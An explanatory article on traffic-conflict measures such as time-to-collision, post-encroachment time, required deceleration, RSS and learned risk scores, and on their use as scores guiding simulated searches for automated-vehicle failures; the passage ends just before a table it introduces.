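# Traffic-conflict measures such as time-to-collision as rewards in the search for self-driving failures

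## Two uses of near misses: judging roads and testing self-driving vehicles

A surrogate safety measure is a quantity computed from the movements of road users that engineers use instead of crash counts to judge safety. The best known is time-to-collision (TTC), the time left until two road users collide if both continue as predicted, usually at constant speed. Traffic engineers have used such measures since the 1970s to find dangerous junctions without waiting for people to get hurt. Testers of automated vehicles now also use them to search for failures in simulation. A computer program generates traffic situations, scores how close each one came to a collision using TTC or a similar measure, and uses the scores to guide its search for situations in which the vehicle fails.

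Both practices use near misses as a substitute for crashes. The evidence that they can be used this way comes from studies of roads, and it is not obvious how much of it applies to testing vehicles.

### Why traffic engineers count conflicts

Engineers judging a road want to know its expected number of crashes, a long-run average that nobody can observe. They can count the crashes that happen, but Laureshyn and Várhelyi (2018) point out in *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique*, a manual for roadside observers, that even a complete count is only an indirect measure. The yearly count varies by chance around this average, even when nothing about the site changes.

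Crash counts at a single site vary widely, as a calculation in the US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) shows. The counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so a site with 100 expected crashes in some period will usually record between 80 and 120. But few sites have that many. One group of 84 American intersections without traffic lights averaged about four crashes a year each, a rate that would take 25 years to reach 100. Over three years, an intersection with 12 expected crashes can easily record anything from 5 to 19.

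An agency that repairs the worst-looking sites will therefore repair some that look bad only by chance. In a hypothetical example from the same report, a consultant sprinkles "safety water" on the eight worst of 84 identical intersections. Crashes there fall from 5.3 a year to 4.0, which was the true rate all along. This effect, called regression to the mean, has made many road improvements look more effective than they were.

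Serious crashes are rarer still. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that 16,750 people died on US roads in the first half of 2026. That is about one death for every 100 million miles of driving.

Minor crashes happen more often, but many are never recorded. A telephone survey for NHTSA, completed in 2010, estimated that about 30 percent of US crashes are not reported to the police, and most of those unreported crashes involve only property damage. The reports that do exist seldom describe the moments before impact. Lightburn (1984), in *The Development of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, observes that the people involved are often too shaken to remember what happened, or too concerned with proving their innocence. The procedure also raises an ethical objection, because the engineer has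 to wait for injuries before acting.

Traffic conflicts offer a way around these problems. A traffic conflict is an observable event in which road users would collide if none of them changed course or speed. Usually one of them avoids the crash by taking evasive action, such as braking or swerving. Conflicts are far more common than crashes, but the ratio depends heavily on which events one counts. Lightburn found 275 conflicts for every injury crash at eight urban T-junctions in Nottingham, and cites an earlier figure of 2,000 to one for rural dual-carriageway intersections. The Federal Highway Administration counted conflicts in simulated traffic and arrived at a ratio of about 20,000 to one.

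The practice is based on a theory that traffic events form a pyramid. Ordinary encounters, in which two road users have an opportunity to collide, are at the base. Conflicts are above them, ranging from slight to serious, and a small number of crashes are at the top. If engineers knew how frequency falls as severity rises, they could count conflicts for a few days and calculate how often crashes occur. Researchers need data to determine whether the relationship is regular enough for this calculation.

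### From brake lights to video

Researchers were interested in near misses well before they had a method for counting them. In the 1950s, some rode along with bus and lorry drivers and noted their errors, while others collected drivers' own reports of "accidents that almost happened". In the late 1960s, General Motors developed the first systematic procedure for observing ordinary traffic from the roadside. According to Lightburn, the company had asked its research laboratories to observe whether its cars performed differently from those of other manufacturers. Perkins and Harris (1968), in *Traffic conflict characteristics*, presented the resulting method as a way to gauge the accident potential of intersections.

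*Evaluation of the Traffic Conflicts Technique* (Glennon and Thorson, 1975) describes how the technique worked. Two observers sat in a car parked 100 to 300 feet from an intersection, one counting conflicts and the other counting traffic. They watched one approach for 15 minutes, spent another 15 writing up the results and moving, then watched the opposite approach. They alternated this way for a ten-hour day, observing each approach for two and a half hours in total. They recorded a conflict when a driver braked or changed lanes to avoid an impending collision, or broke a traffic rule, even with no other vehicle nearby. More than 20 written criteria sorted these events into five types, such as left-turn and rear-end conflicts. Highway departments in Washington, Ohio and Virginia soon applied the procedure to 886 intersection approaches.

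Critics soon objected that brake lights, though easy to see, are a poor sign of danger. Cautious drivers brake early for no pressing reason, and others do not brake even when they should. Sometimes the right response is to accelerate, which does not turn on the brake lights. The lights also look the same whether the driver makes an emergency stop or touches the pedal lightly. In Britain in 1971, a researcher named Spicer partly addressed these objections by grading each event on a five-point scale, from precautionary braking to a serious collision. The Swedish technique, which researchers at Lund University developed in the same decade, replaced the general impression with two quantities: the time remaining to the collision when the first road user begins to brake or swerve, and that road user's speed at that moment.

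Observers had to estimate both by eye, which was expensive. The Lund training course takes a week, and the skill fades without practice. Conflict studies became less common after the early 1990s, which Laureshyn and Várhelyi attribute mainly to the cost of human observers. Automated video analysis has since revived them. Software can follow every road user through a recording and compute each encounter's TTC or post-encroachment time (PET), which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. Automation also makes longer observation practical, which helps because safer roads produce fewer conflicts as well as fewer crashes. In 2000 researchers thought 30 hours of observation was enough for one site, but by 2017 others found 75 to 80 hours barely sufficient.

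### Searching for failures in simulation

Automated vehicles now drive on public roads (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*), and their developers face a problem similar to the traffic engineer's. A reasonably good vehicle so rarely gets into serious trouble that ordinary test driving reveals little about when it will. Developers therefore test in simulation, where they can create dangerous situations cheaply. They also borrowed the traffic engineer's surrogate safety measures, which are usually called "criticality metrics" in vehicle testing. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) reviews dozens of them.

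A simulator still needs scenarios to run, and the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) names three sources: expert knowledge, recorded data, and search. Search works as a loop, as in *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026). In one of its scenarios, a slower car cuts into the lane of the vehicle under test, the automated vehicle whose failures the testers want to find. Four numbers define each version of the scenario: the target speed of the vehicle under test, the distance at which the other car starts to cut in, how long the manoeuvre takes, and the difference in speed between the two vehicles.

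The program begins with 15 scenarios spread across the permitted ranges. A simulator runs the vehicle under test through each one, and the program uses the record of each run to compute a pass-or-fail verdict and a score. It then selects scenarios with good scores as parents, combines numbers from pairs of parents, changes some slightly at random, and sends the resulting scenarios to the simulator. The program repeats this process until it reaches the time limit of two and a half hours, then returns every scenario in which the vehicle failed.

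The score guides the search by showing which of two safe runs came closer to a collision. Early in a search nearly every run may end safely, so a pass-or-fail result alone would give the program no reason to prefer one scenario to another. In reinforcement learning this score is called the reward. Optimisation researchers call it a fitness or objective function, and sometimes minimise it instead of maximising it, but its role is the same. The adversary is whatever the search controls to raise the reward, whether a simulated driver or a set of scenario parameters.

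Searches differ mainly in how they choose the next scenario. Genetic algorithms, such as the one just described, breed new scenarios from the best earlier ones. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to pick the next run. Reinforcement learning trains an adversary that chooses its actions as the scenario unfolds, so it can respond to the vehicle under test. These methods can also be combined. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) first train an adversary that can change lanes, speed up, slow down or hold its course, then replay its successful attacks while a genetic algorithm varies the starting positions and speeds.

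Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, argue that reinforcement learning is poorly suited to development work because developers must retrain the adversary each time the driving software changes.

The word "surrogate" has two unrelated meanings in this work. Surrogate safety measures, such as TTC and PET, stand in for crashes. A surrogate model is a statistical approximation of a simulator that takes little computation to run. The framework of Awasthi and colleagues uses both in one loop. It computes TTC or PET from each simulated run, then updates a surrogate model that predicts the scores of scenarios that have not been run yet.

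Some testers have borrowed the concept of a traffic conflict as well as the measures. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first search for scenarios that contain as many conflicts as possible, then alter those scenarios to produce collisions. They define a conflict as two vehicles reaching the same place within a short interval, which is close to the idea behind PET.

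### Three jobs for one measure

A single cut-in shows how much the purpose matters. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second when another, travelling at 25, moves into its lane 10 metres ahead. The gap closes at 5 metres per second, so the time-to-collision (TTC) is 2 seconds. Half a second later the first driver brakes hard and the danger passes. The minimum TTC, the lowest value during the encounter, is 1.5 seconds.

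A traffic engineer with a camera over the road adds this event to a count of encounters whose minimum TTC fell below a threshold, perhaps 2 seconds. Both drivers may have judged the cut-in perfectly well, but the count will still be useful if roads with many such events tend to have many crashes.

A developer with thousands of hours of recorded driving can use the same threshold to pick out cut-ins that deserve a closer look and may become test scenarios. A false alarm wastes a little time, but a dangerous cut-in that the filter misses goes unreviewed. For a first pass, Westhofen and colleagues therefore accept metrics that flag too much, as long as they catch nearly all the critical situations. They warn that TTC alone is unlikely to do so, even on a highway.

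A search tries to make minimum TTC as low as possible. It constructs cut-ins rather than sampling them from traffic, and keeps the ones that score well. It might shrink the gap to 5 metres and make the merging car 10 metres per second slower than the vehicle under test, for a TTC of half a second. That greatly improves the score, but even instant braking could not have prevented the crash, because a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs more than 6 metres to shed that difference in speed. Humeniuk and colleagues treat a collision after a cut-in at an unsafe distance as an invalid failure, in contrast to one in which the vehicle under test runs into a car that braked from a safe distance ahead. Testers want the second kind, an avoidable collision, meaning one that a competent driver or a reference driving policy would have prevented in the same scenario.

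Traffic engineers call a measure valid when it reflects the expected number or severity of crashes, and they have tested this largely by comparing conflict counts with crash records. Such comparisons are directly relevant to counting events, but a tester who relies on them to steer a search has to make four assumptions that a good correlation between conflicts and crashes does not establish. The first is that a relation found among human drivers also holds for driving software. Westhofen and colleagues caution that the traditional measures, including TTC, were built chiefly to analyse human behaviour. The second assumption is that a relation found in everyday traffic still holds when a program selects scenarios for their extreme scores. The third is that the measure can guide the search usefully while the vehicle is still far from crashing, and the fourth is that the crashes the search eventually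 finds are avoidable.

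## Time-to-collision and its alternatives, and the cases where they mislead

All four assumptions are about a number that someone has to calculate, and many of its weaknesses come from the calculation. When one vehicle follows another, TTC is the gap between them divided by the closing speed:

TTC = gap / (follower's speed − leader's speed)

If a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) is 10 metres behind another travelling at 15, the gap closes at 5 metres per second and TTC is 2 seconds, as in the earlier cut-in. If the follower is no faster than the leader, the gap never closes and TTC is infinite. The closing speed is the vehicle's own speed when it approaches a stationary obstacle, and the sum of the two speeds when two vehicles approach head-on.

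When the two speeds are almost equal, TTC becomes very large, and small measurement errors change it greatly. Some software leaves out such pairs of vehicles. *hia-gat* (2026), a system for predicting conflicts on freeways, computes TTC only when the follower is more than half a foot per second faster than the leader.

Much of TTC's appeal is its simple formula. In *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data*, Lu, He and colleagues (2021) compared six measures on 85 recorded rear-end conflicts. TTC took the least time to compute, but it did poorly on how early it revealed a risk and how well it held up under varying conditions. They also set each measure's threshold to catch every high-risk event in their data. For TTC, that threshold was slightly above 4 seconds, while other studies commonly use 1.5 to 3.

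### How the prediction determines the answer

TTC predicts a collision that usually does not happen, because someone brakes or turns. Its value depends on how the engineer assumes the cars will move over the next few seconds. The formula above assumes both speeds stay constant, but other assumptions give different values for the same starting positions and speeds. If the leader in the example is assumed to brake at 6 metres per second squared, the cars meet after 1.2 seconds. If the leader holds its speed and the follower brakes at 2 metres per second squared, they never meet and TTC is infinite.

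Engineers call the version with acceleration modified TTC. It is the smallest positive time *t* that solves

gap = closing speed × *t* + ½ × closing acceleration × *t*²

where the closing acceleration is the follower's acceleration minus the leader's. Many engineers keep the speeds constant anyway. As Lu and colleagues point out, estimates of acceleration are noisy, so including them can make the result worse. A constant speed is also a fair guess for a moment or two. *HERMES* (2026), a method for predicting conflicts at intersections with traffic lights, cites a 2024 finding that TTC performed worse once the prediction reached more than about two seconds ahead.

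When paths cross, there is no single gap to divide by the closing speed, so TTC needs a more general definition. Westhofen and colleagues define it as the earliest time at which the predicted positions of the two road users coincide, or infinity if they never do. This definition doesn't specify what counts as a "position", and that choice can determine the result.

Suppose two cars approach a junction at right angles, both at 10 metres per second, with their centres 20 and 21 metres from where their paths cross. If the software treats each car as a point, the first reaches the crossing after 2.0 seconds and the second after 2.1, so they never meet and TTC is infinite. If it treats them as rectangles 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, they collide after about 1.8 seconds.

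Point-based TTC, which treats each vehicle as a point, is infinite for most encounters on near-perpendicular paths, including many that would end in a crash. Westhofen and colleagues trace this observation to 1978 and advise against relying on TTC alone at urban intersections. Using the vehicles' full outlines removes much of the problem. Another remedy is to predict several possible paths for each road user and check for a collision between any of them.

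### Scoring a whole encounter

TTC has a value at every instant, but a conflict count or a search needs one value per encounter, usually the minimum TTC. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of simulated driving scenarios, classifies each run as unsafe, near-miss or safe by comparing its minimum TTC with thresholds of 0.5 and 1.0 seconds. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) explains that the score of nuPlan, a common benchmark for planning software, also includes minimum TTC, along with progress and comfort.

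There is little agreement on how low TTC must be to count as dangerous. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*, found thresholds in the literature ranging from 1 to 4 seconds.

Minimum TTC depends on a single moment, usually after someone has reacted. Time to accident, which the Swedish roadside observers learned to estimate, is the TTC when the first road user begins to brake or swerve, so it does not depend on how well the reaction worked.

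Two further scores take account of duration. Time-exposed TTC is the total time for which TTC stays below a chosen threshold. Time-integrated TTC also counts how far below the threshold it goes, by adding up the shortfall over time:

time-integrated TTC = ∫ (threshold − TTC) d*t*, over the time when TTC is below the threshold

With a threshold of 2 seconds, consider a driver who closes on a slower car at constant speed until TTC is 1.5 seconds, then changes lanes. TTC falls by one second per second, so it is below the threshold for half a second, which is the time-exposed value. The time-integrated value is 0.125 seconds squared. A second driver approaches in the same way but brakes just enough to keep TTC at 1.5 seconds for three more seconds before changing lanes. Minimum TTC is again 1.5 seconds, but the time-exposed value rises to 3.5 seconds and the time-integrated value to about 1.6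 seconds squared.

Neither summary suits every purpose. Westhofen and colleagues decline to recommend a best way to reduce a measure that changes over time to one number, and call for experiments that compare the options.

### Near misses without a collision course

A road user can miss another by a fraction of a second without the two ever having been on a collision course. TTC is then infinite throughout. Post-encroachment time (PET) covers these cases:

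PET = time the second road user enters the shared area − time the first one leaves it

In the junction example, suppose the second car starts 30 metres from the crossing point instead of 21. The first car clears the shared area after about 2.3 seconds and the second enters it after about 2.7. They miss each other by 0.4 seconds, but an engineer who looked only at TTC would not record a conflict.

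PET uses only observed times, so it requires no prediction but cannot be computed until both road users have passed. If one of them stops, it is undefined. In an experiment with an automated vehicle on a fixed track, *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) calculated PET only for people who crossed in front of the vehicle. TTC could also cover those who stopped short, provided they had been on a collision course.

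Time advantage, which can be calculated during an encounter, is the PET that would result if both road users kept their current speeds and paths. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, found that on crossing paths, time advantage tends to drop to nearly zero even when the risk is low. This makes it a poor way to tell dangerous encounters from ordinary ones.

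PET also leaves out speed. Two cyclists who miss each other by 0.4 seconds at walking pace get the same value as two cars that do so at 80 kilometres per hour. The conflict index, which Westhofen and colleagues describe, adds an estimate of the energy that a collision would have released:

conflict index = α × energy released / e^(β × PET)

Here α is the share of the energy that would reach the occupants, and β controls how quickly the estimated chance of a collision falls as PET grows. An engineer has to calibrate both for local conditions.

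### The same two seconds at different speeds

A car parking at 1 metre per second, 2 metres from an obstacle, has a TTC of 2 seconds. A car approaching a stationary queue at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) from 40 metres away has the same TTC.

The required deceleration, also known as the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, separates them. It is the steady braking that would remove the closing speed just as the gap runs out:

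required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

The parking car needs 0.25 metres per second squared, which the driver would barely feel. The other needs 5, which is hard braking. Because the gap equals closing speed times TTC, the braking needed also equals closing speed divided by twice the TTC. Among encounters with the same TTC, it is therefore proportional to the closing speed.

The formula applies when the leader holds its speed and the follower brakes at once. If the leader is braking, the follower must match that too, so Westhofen and colleagues add the leader's deceleration to the result. A delay in braking matters even more. If the driver approaching the queue takes one second to react, only 20 metres remain and the required deceleration doubles to 10 metres per second squared, which is more than most cars can manage. The parking driver needs only 0.5 metres per second squared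 after the same delay.

A vehicle's maximum deceleration depends on the road and the vehicle itself. The brake threat number divides the required deceleration by this maximum. A value of 1 or more means braking alone cannot prevent the crash. For the car approaching the queue, the number is about 0.6 if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and 1.25 if a wet road limits it to 4.

These measures describe how hard it would be to avoid a collision. Delta-V describes how bad the collision would be. It is the change in speed that the impact forces on a vehicle, which depends on both masses. For two vehicles travelling along the same line that stay together after impact, the change for the first is

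Delta-V = closing speed × mass of the other vehicle / combined mass

When two cars of equal mass collide at a closing speed of 20 metres per second, each car's velocity changes by 10 metres per second. If a 1.5-tonne car hits a 15-tonne lorry at the same closing speed, the car's velocity changes by about 18 metres per second and the lorry's by less than 2. Westhofen and colleagues cite a rule by which the probability of a death is roughly (Delta-V / 31.74)⁴, where Delta-V is this change in velocity in metres per second. The rule gives about 1 percent for the equal cars and 11 percent for the car that hits the lorry.

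Delta-V does not measure how likely a collision is. It would be very high for an imagined crash between a lorry and a car that are passing safely in opposite lanes. Extended Delta-V, which Laureshyn and colleagues proposed in 2017, therefore allows for braking in the time left before the imagined impact. If there is plenty of time, braking removes most of the speed from the calculation.

### Close following at equal speed

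If one car follows another 5 metres behind, and both drive at 30 metres per second, the gap stays constant and TTC is infinite. The required deceleration and the Delta-V at their current speeds are both zero.

Suppose the leader brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the follower brakes equally hard one second later. By then, the leader has slowed to 24 metres per second and the gap has shrunk from 5 metres to 2. Both cars now slow at the same rate, so they keep closing at 6 metres per second. They collide a third of a second later, about 1.3 seconds after the leader began to brake.

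TTC falls late in this sequence. It drops below 2 seconds almost 0.4 seconds after the braking began, less than a second before the impact. A warning system or a conflict count based on TTC would have rated the preceding minutes as safe. Both Lu and colleagues and Gamerdinger and colleagues identify this as a basic weakness of the measure.

A simple remedy is time headway, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position. Measured bumper to bumper, it is 5 metres divided by 30 metres per second, or 0.17 seconds. Headway shows that the follower has no time to react, but it doesn't measure whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Lu and colleagues cite a 2003 comparison in which short headways were about equally common at different locations, while the share of low TTC values varied between them.

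The potential index for collision with urgent deceleration applies the braking scenario directly. *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* (2023) defines it as the distance that would separate the two cars if both braked equally hard to a standstill and the follower started braking after a reaction time. Here the result is 5 − 30 = −25 metres, so the follower would need 25 more metres to stop without a collision.

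Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017, turns similar reasoning into rules for automated driving. It sets a minimum distance that the follower must keep so that it can stop in time even if the leader brakes as hard as possible:

safe distance = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*₁ − *v*₂² / 2*b*₂

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and ρ is the follower's response time. The follower may accelerate at *a* during that time, then brakes at *b*₁ or harder. The leader brakes at no more than *b*₂. If the formula gives a negative value, the safe distance is zero.

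If the follower takes one second to respond, does not accelerate during that second, and both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared, the safe distance at 30 metres per second is 30 metres. The actual gap is 5 metres. If the follower might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that second, the safe distance rises to 41 metres. RSS has a corresponding rule for sideways distance, and Westhofen and colleagues count a situation as dangerous only when both distances are too short.

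The table shows four of these measures for the worked cases, assuming equal vehicle masses, stationary obstacles in the last two rows, and the simpler RSS values just used.

| Situation | TTC | Required deceleration | Delta-V at current speeds | Actual gap and RSS safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, 10 m behind a car at 15 m/s | 2 s | 1.25 m/s² | 2.5 m/s | 10 m, needs 35 m |
| 30 m/s, 5 m behind a car at 30 m/s | infinite | 0 | 0 | 5 m, needs 30 m |
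| Closing at 1 m/s from 2 m | 2 s | 0.25 m/s² | 0.5 m/s | 2 m, needs 1.1 m |
| Closing at 20 m/s from 40 m | 2 s | 5 m/s² | 10 m/s | 40 m, needs 53 m |

RSS is the only one of the four to flag the close follower. It does so because it accounts for braking that the leader has not yet done, so the result depends on how hard the leader might brake. Gamerdinger and colleagues count the lack of a threshold as an advantage of RSS, but an engineer still has to choose a response time and three accelerations, which determine what RSS flags, as a threshold would. Westhofen and colleagues add that RSS fails to cover some cases on slopes and varying road surfaces, and does not allow for errors in the vehicle's perception.

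Assuming the worst can also exaggerate danger. Worst-case TTC is the shortest time in which two road users could collide if each could move in any physically possible way. For the close followers, it would be about one second if the leader could brake at 8 metres per second squared while the follower accelerated at 2. But two cars passing normally in opposite lanes would also have a very short worst-case TTC, since either could swerve into the other.

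### How the response changes the score

The measures discussed so far can also rank encounters wrongly because of what the drivers did. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 20 metres per second. Its driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared when the queue is 40 metres away, and stops with 15 metres to spare. TTC was 2 seconds when the braking began and never fell below 1.9. Another driver, who is parking, rolls towards a wall at 1 metre per second and brakes gently with 1 metre to go, so minimum TTC is 1 second. Minimum TTC therefore ranks the parking manoeuvre as much more dangerous than the emergency stop.

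Johnsson (2020), in *Surrogate Measures of Safety with a Focus on Vulnerable Road Users*, argues that such results arise because minimum TTC and PET depend on both the initial conditions of an encounter and any evasive action that follows, without separating the two. An encounter that began dangerously but was resolved by effective evasive action can therefore look the same as one that was harmless all along. For example, if a car brakes sharply for a pedestrian, it arrives at the crossing point long after the pedestrian has left. PET is then high, which normally indicates safety.

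Time to accident comes closer to describing how the encounter started, especially when combined with speed, as in the Swedish technique. The emergency stop then has a time to accident of 2 seconds at 20 metres per second, and the parking manoeuvre has 1 second at 1 metre per second. The emergency stop is more severe despite the longer time because its speed is higher. This only works if someone can tell when the evasive action began. Johnsson also notes that two road users may nearly collide without either of them reacting, or even seeing the other, so there is no evasive action to time.

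Minimum TTC can also miss conflicts in which someone swerves. A cyclist can turn away from a car so quickly that the two leave the collision course while TTC is still high. Some researchers have tried to measure the evasive action itself, using how fast a motorcycle turns or how a pedestrian's steps change. But like brake lights, these signs don't always indicate a conflict, since a pedestrian who runs across the road may only be in a hurry.

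The required deceleration has the opposite fault, because it counts braking as the only way out. To avoid the queue by steering, a car 1.8 metres wide that is heading straight for an equally wide car must move 1.8 metres sideways before it arrives. If neither vehicle has any sideways motion at the start, the sideways acceleration needed is

required lateral acceleration = 2 × sideways distance / TTC²

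With a TTC of 2 seconds, steering clear requires a lateral acceleration of 0.9 metres per second squared, compared with a deceleration of 5 for braking. If the next lane is free, the situation is far less demanding than the required deceleration suggests. Steering may be impossible if another car occupies that lane, but the formula covers only two road users and leaves out the third.

The same calculation explains why controlled close passes can score as dangerous. Suppose a driver intends to pass close to a parked car, and at the current heading the two vehicles would overlap by 10 centimetres. TTC might be 1.5 seconds, the same as if the driver were heading squarely for the parked car. At that point, avoiding the 10-centimetre overlap takes a sideways acceleration of less than 0.1 metres per second squared, compared with 1.6 metres per second squared for a full overlap of 1.8 metres. The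 smaller correction is a tiny steering movement that the driver was going to make anyway.

PET has the same problem when a cyclist deliberately passes just behind a slow car. The cyclist and driver may have seen each other and adjusted early, but the short interval between them still counts as a near miss. PET can be the same for this controlled pass as for a collision avoided by luck.

### Measures in two dimensions

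Several of these failures arise because TTC describes motion along a line. Recent measures use the vehicles' positions, outlines and headings. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a 2024 framework that predicts the area each road user will occupy and defines TTC as the time until those areas first overlap. The framework can account for acceleration and turning as well as speed. The familiar one-dimensional formula is a special case of this framework, and its values can differ substantially from those of the fuller version.

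This fixes the failure on near-perpendicular paths and makes TTC usable for merging, turning and lane changes. It does not fix the close-following case if the prediction still has both cars continuing at equal speed. The parking car and the car approaching the queue also still have the same TTC, because the result is still a time even with better geometry.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI2-Active Safety*, work on the prediction instead. They model the vehicle's steering and acceleration and the slope of the road, and use a neural network to predict several possible paths for each surrounding vehicle. The network processes groups of vehicles together, such as all those approaching a merge. Each predicted path has a probability, so the calculation produces a range of TTC values with their probabilities. For the close followers, such a method could account for the leader braking, but only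 if the network assigns braking some probability.

The measure proposed by Cheng and colleagues replaces time with effort. They call it evasive acceleration. First they predict how the position of one road user relative to the other will change if neither responds. They then add a constant acceleration in some direction and check whether the two still collide. Evasive acceleration is the smallest such acceleration, over all directions, that prevents the collision. In symbols, if **r**(*t*) is the predicted relative position after *t* seconds, it is the smallest length of a vector **a** for which

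**r**(*t*) + ½**a***t*²

never reaches a position in which the vehicles overlap, within the period of the prediction.

The car approaching the queue can avoid a collision most easily by steering, which gives an evasive acceleration of about 0.9 metres per second squared. The parking car needs only gentle braking, so its value is at most 0.25. The value for the controlled close pass is below 0.1. Evasive acceleration therefore distinguishes encounters that have similar TTC values, and it does not exaggerate the danger when a slight correction is enough.

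Evasive acceleration also tracks the end of a conflict better than two-dimensional TTC does. In one recorded merge that Cheng and colleagues analyse, a car slows down to let another go first. Evasive acceleration rises to 1.2 metres per second squared, then starts to fall once the car is braking hard enough. TTC keeps falling, indicating growing danger, even though the conflict is nearly over. It reaches its minimum of 1.6 seconds when the evasive acceleration still needed is only 0.07 metres per second squared. A moment later the predicted paths no longer touch, and TTC jumps to infinity.

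A comparison of evasive acceleration with several other measures used 658 reconstructed crashes and more than 40,000 ordinary encounters. Evasive acceleration had a 93 percent chance of ranking a random moment between 1.5 and 0.1 seconds before impact above the worst moment of a random ordinary encounter. For the other measures, the chance ranged from 46 to 87 percent. Calculating evasive acceleration takes about 5 milliseconds per instant, which is fast enough for large collections of driving data.

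Close following at equal speed is still a problem, because no collision is predicted and the required evasive acceleration is therefore zero. The definition also includes only two road users, so a swerve can count as easy even where a barrier or another car would make it impossible.

### Measures learned from driving data

Another approach is to train a statistical model to identify dangerous situations. These models differ mainly in their training examples, and the choice of examples affects which failures they correct.

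The generalised surrogate safety measure of Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, learns from normal driving and needs no examples of crashes. A neural network predicts how much space road users usually leave between them under given conditions, such as speed and direction. The score shows how unusually small the actual spacing is. If *s* is the spacing, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its logarithm in normal driving under those conditions, then

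score = 1 − Φ((ln *s* − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score near 1 means that almost everyone leaves more space.

This addresses the close-following case. If drivers at 30 metres per second typically leave 30 metres, and σ is 0.5, a gap of 5 metres scores 0.9998 even when the gap is not closing. But Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* that unusual behaviour is not always dangerous and common behaviour is not always safe. If most drivers on a road follow too closely, for example, a model trained on that road will treat close following as normal.

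Other models learn from formulas. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* presents a score that adapts to the situation but keeps its central estimate within set limits of a physical formula. The limits stop the learned part from straying too far from known mechanics, but they also preserve some of the formula's assumptions.

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, trained a network to score whole traffic scenes rather than pairs of road users. They computed the risk in recorded traffic using one model of the space that concerns a driver and another of how severe a collision would be. They then trained the network to predict these risk values from the preceding few moments, so that it could search large collections of recordings quickly. In one dataset, it had a 79 percent chance of ranking a hazardous scene above a harmless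 one. Since the network was trained to reproduce the two models' results, it is likely to repeat their mistakes.

Li and colleagues use recorded crashes and near-crashes, but avoid having to say exactly how dangerous each moment was. Their method needs only pairs of moments in which one is more dangerous than the other. A moment shortly before a crash should score higher than an earlier one in the same event, and a moment from a conflict should score higher than one from ordinary driving. They create further pairs by taking a recorded situation and making one thing worse, for instance by shortening the gap or raising the closing speed. The network learns a score *R* such that the probability of the first moment being the more dangerous is

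1 / (1 + e^−(*R*₁ − *R*₂))

The pairs with shortened gaps teach the network that less space means more risk, whatever the closing speed. In one example crash, several conventional measures fell almost to zero when the two vehicles' speeds briefly became similar, before the danger increased again. The learned score dipped but stayed fairly high.

The network was trained on 180 conflicts and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car study, which recorded a year of everyday driving in the United States. Each measure's warning threshold was set to catch at least 90 percent of the dangerous sequences, and the measures were compared by the share of safe sequences that did not trigger a false alarm. On events from the same study, the learned score averaged 97 percent, against 80 percent for two-dimensional TTC. On crashes from a larger American study not used in training, the figures were 86 percent for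 the learned score, 77 percent for the measure based on normal driving, and 52 percent for two-dimensional TTC.

The learned score also gave earlier warnings, on average 4.3 seconds before the end of the event in the 100-Car data, compared with 3.3 seconds for two-dimensional TTC. Many of the recorded conflicts probably began not long before these warnings, since the sequences could start as late as 4.5 seconds before impact. In some cases, the network may therefore have classified a sequence as dangerous from its opening moments rather than tracking the danger as it grew.

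The source of the training examples mattered a great deal. Li and colleagues also trained the network only on simulated conflicts, in which a standard car-following model controlled the vehicles. When they tested it on real driving, its average on the same false-alarm measure fell to about 20 percent. Adding simulated examples to real ones helped when there were few real ones, but made almost no difference once there were enough real ones.

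## What it means for a surrogate measure to be valid

The comparisons of evasive acceleration and the learned scores tested whether a measure can distinguish the moments before a crash from ordinary driving. An engineer who judges a junction needs to know how many crashes will happen there in an average year. A measure that detects danger two seconds before impact can still give a poor estimate of that number, for instance if drivers at one junction are much better at escaping danger than drivers at another.

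### Estimating crashes from conflicts

Researchers disagreed for years about how to judge such estimates. Some called a conflict technique valid if it predicted later crash counts, others if conflicts and crashes correlated strongly. Hauer and Garder (1986), in *Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, asked instead how well the technique estimates the expected number of crashes. The estimate multiplies the conflicts of each type by a crash-to-conflict ratio, the probability that a conflict of that type ends in a crash:

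expected crashes = sum over all types of (number of conflicts × crash-to-conflict ratio)

The Federal Highway Administration's *Relationships Between Traffic Conflicts and Accidents* (1985) gives ratios between conflicts and accidents for intersections around Kansas City. The ratios cover daytime traffic from Monday to Thursday, or about 209 days a year. The table applies two of them to an imaginary busy intersection with traffic lights.

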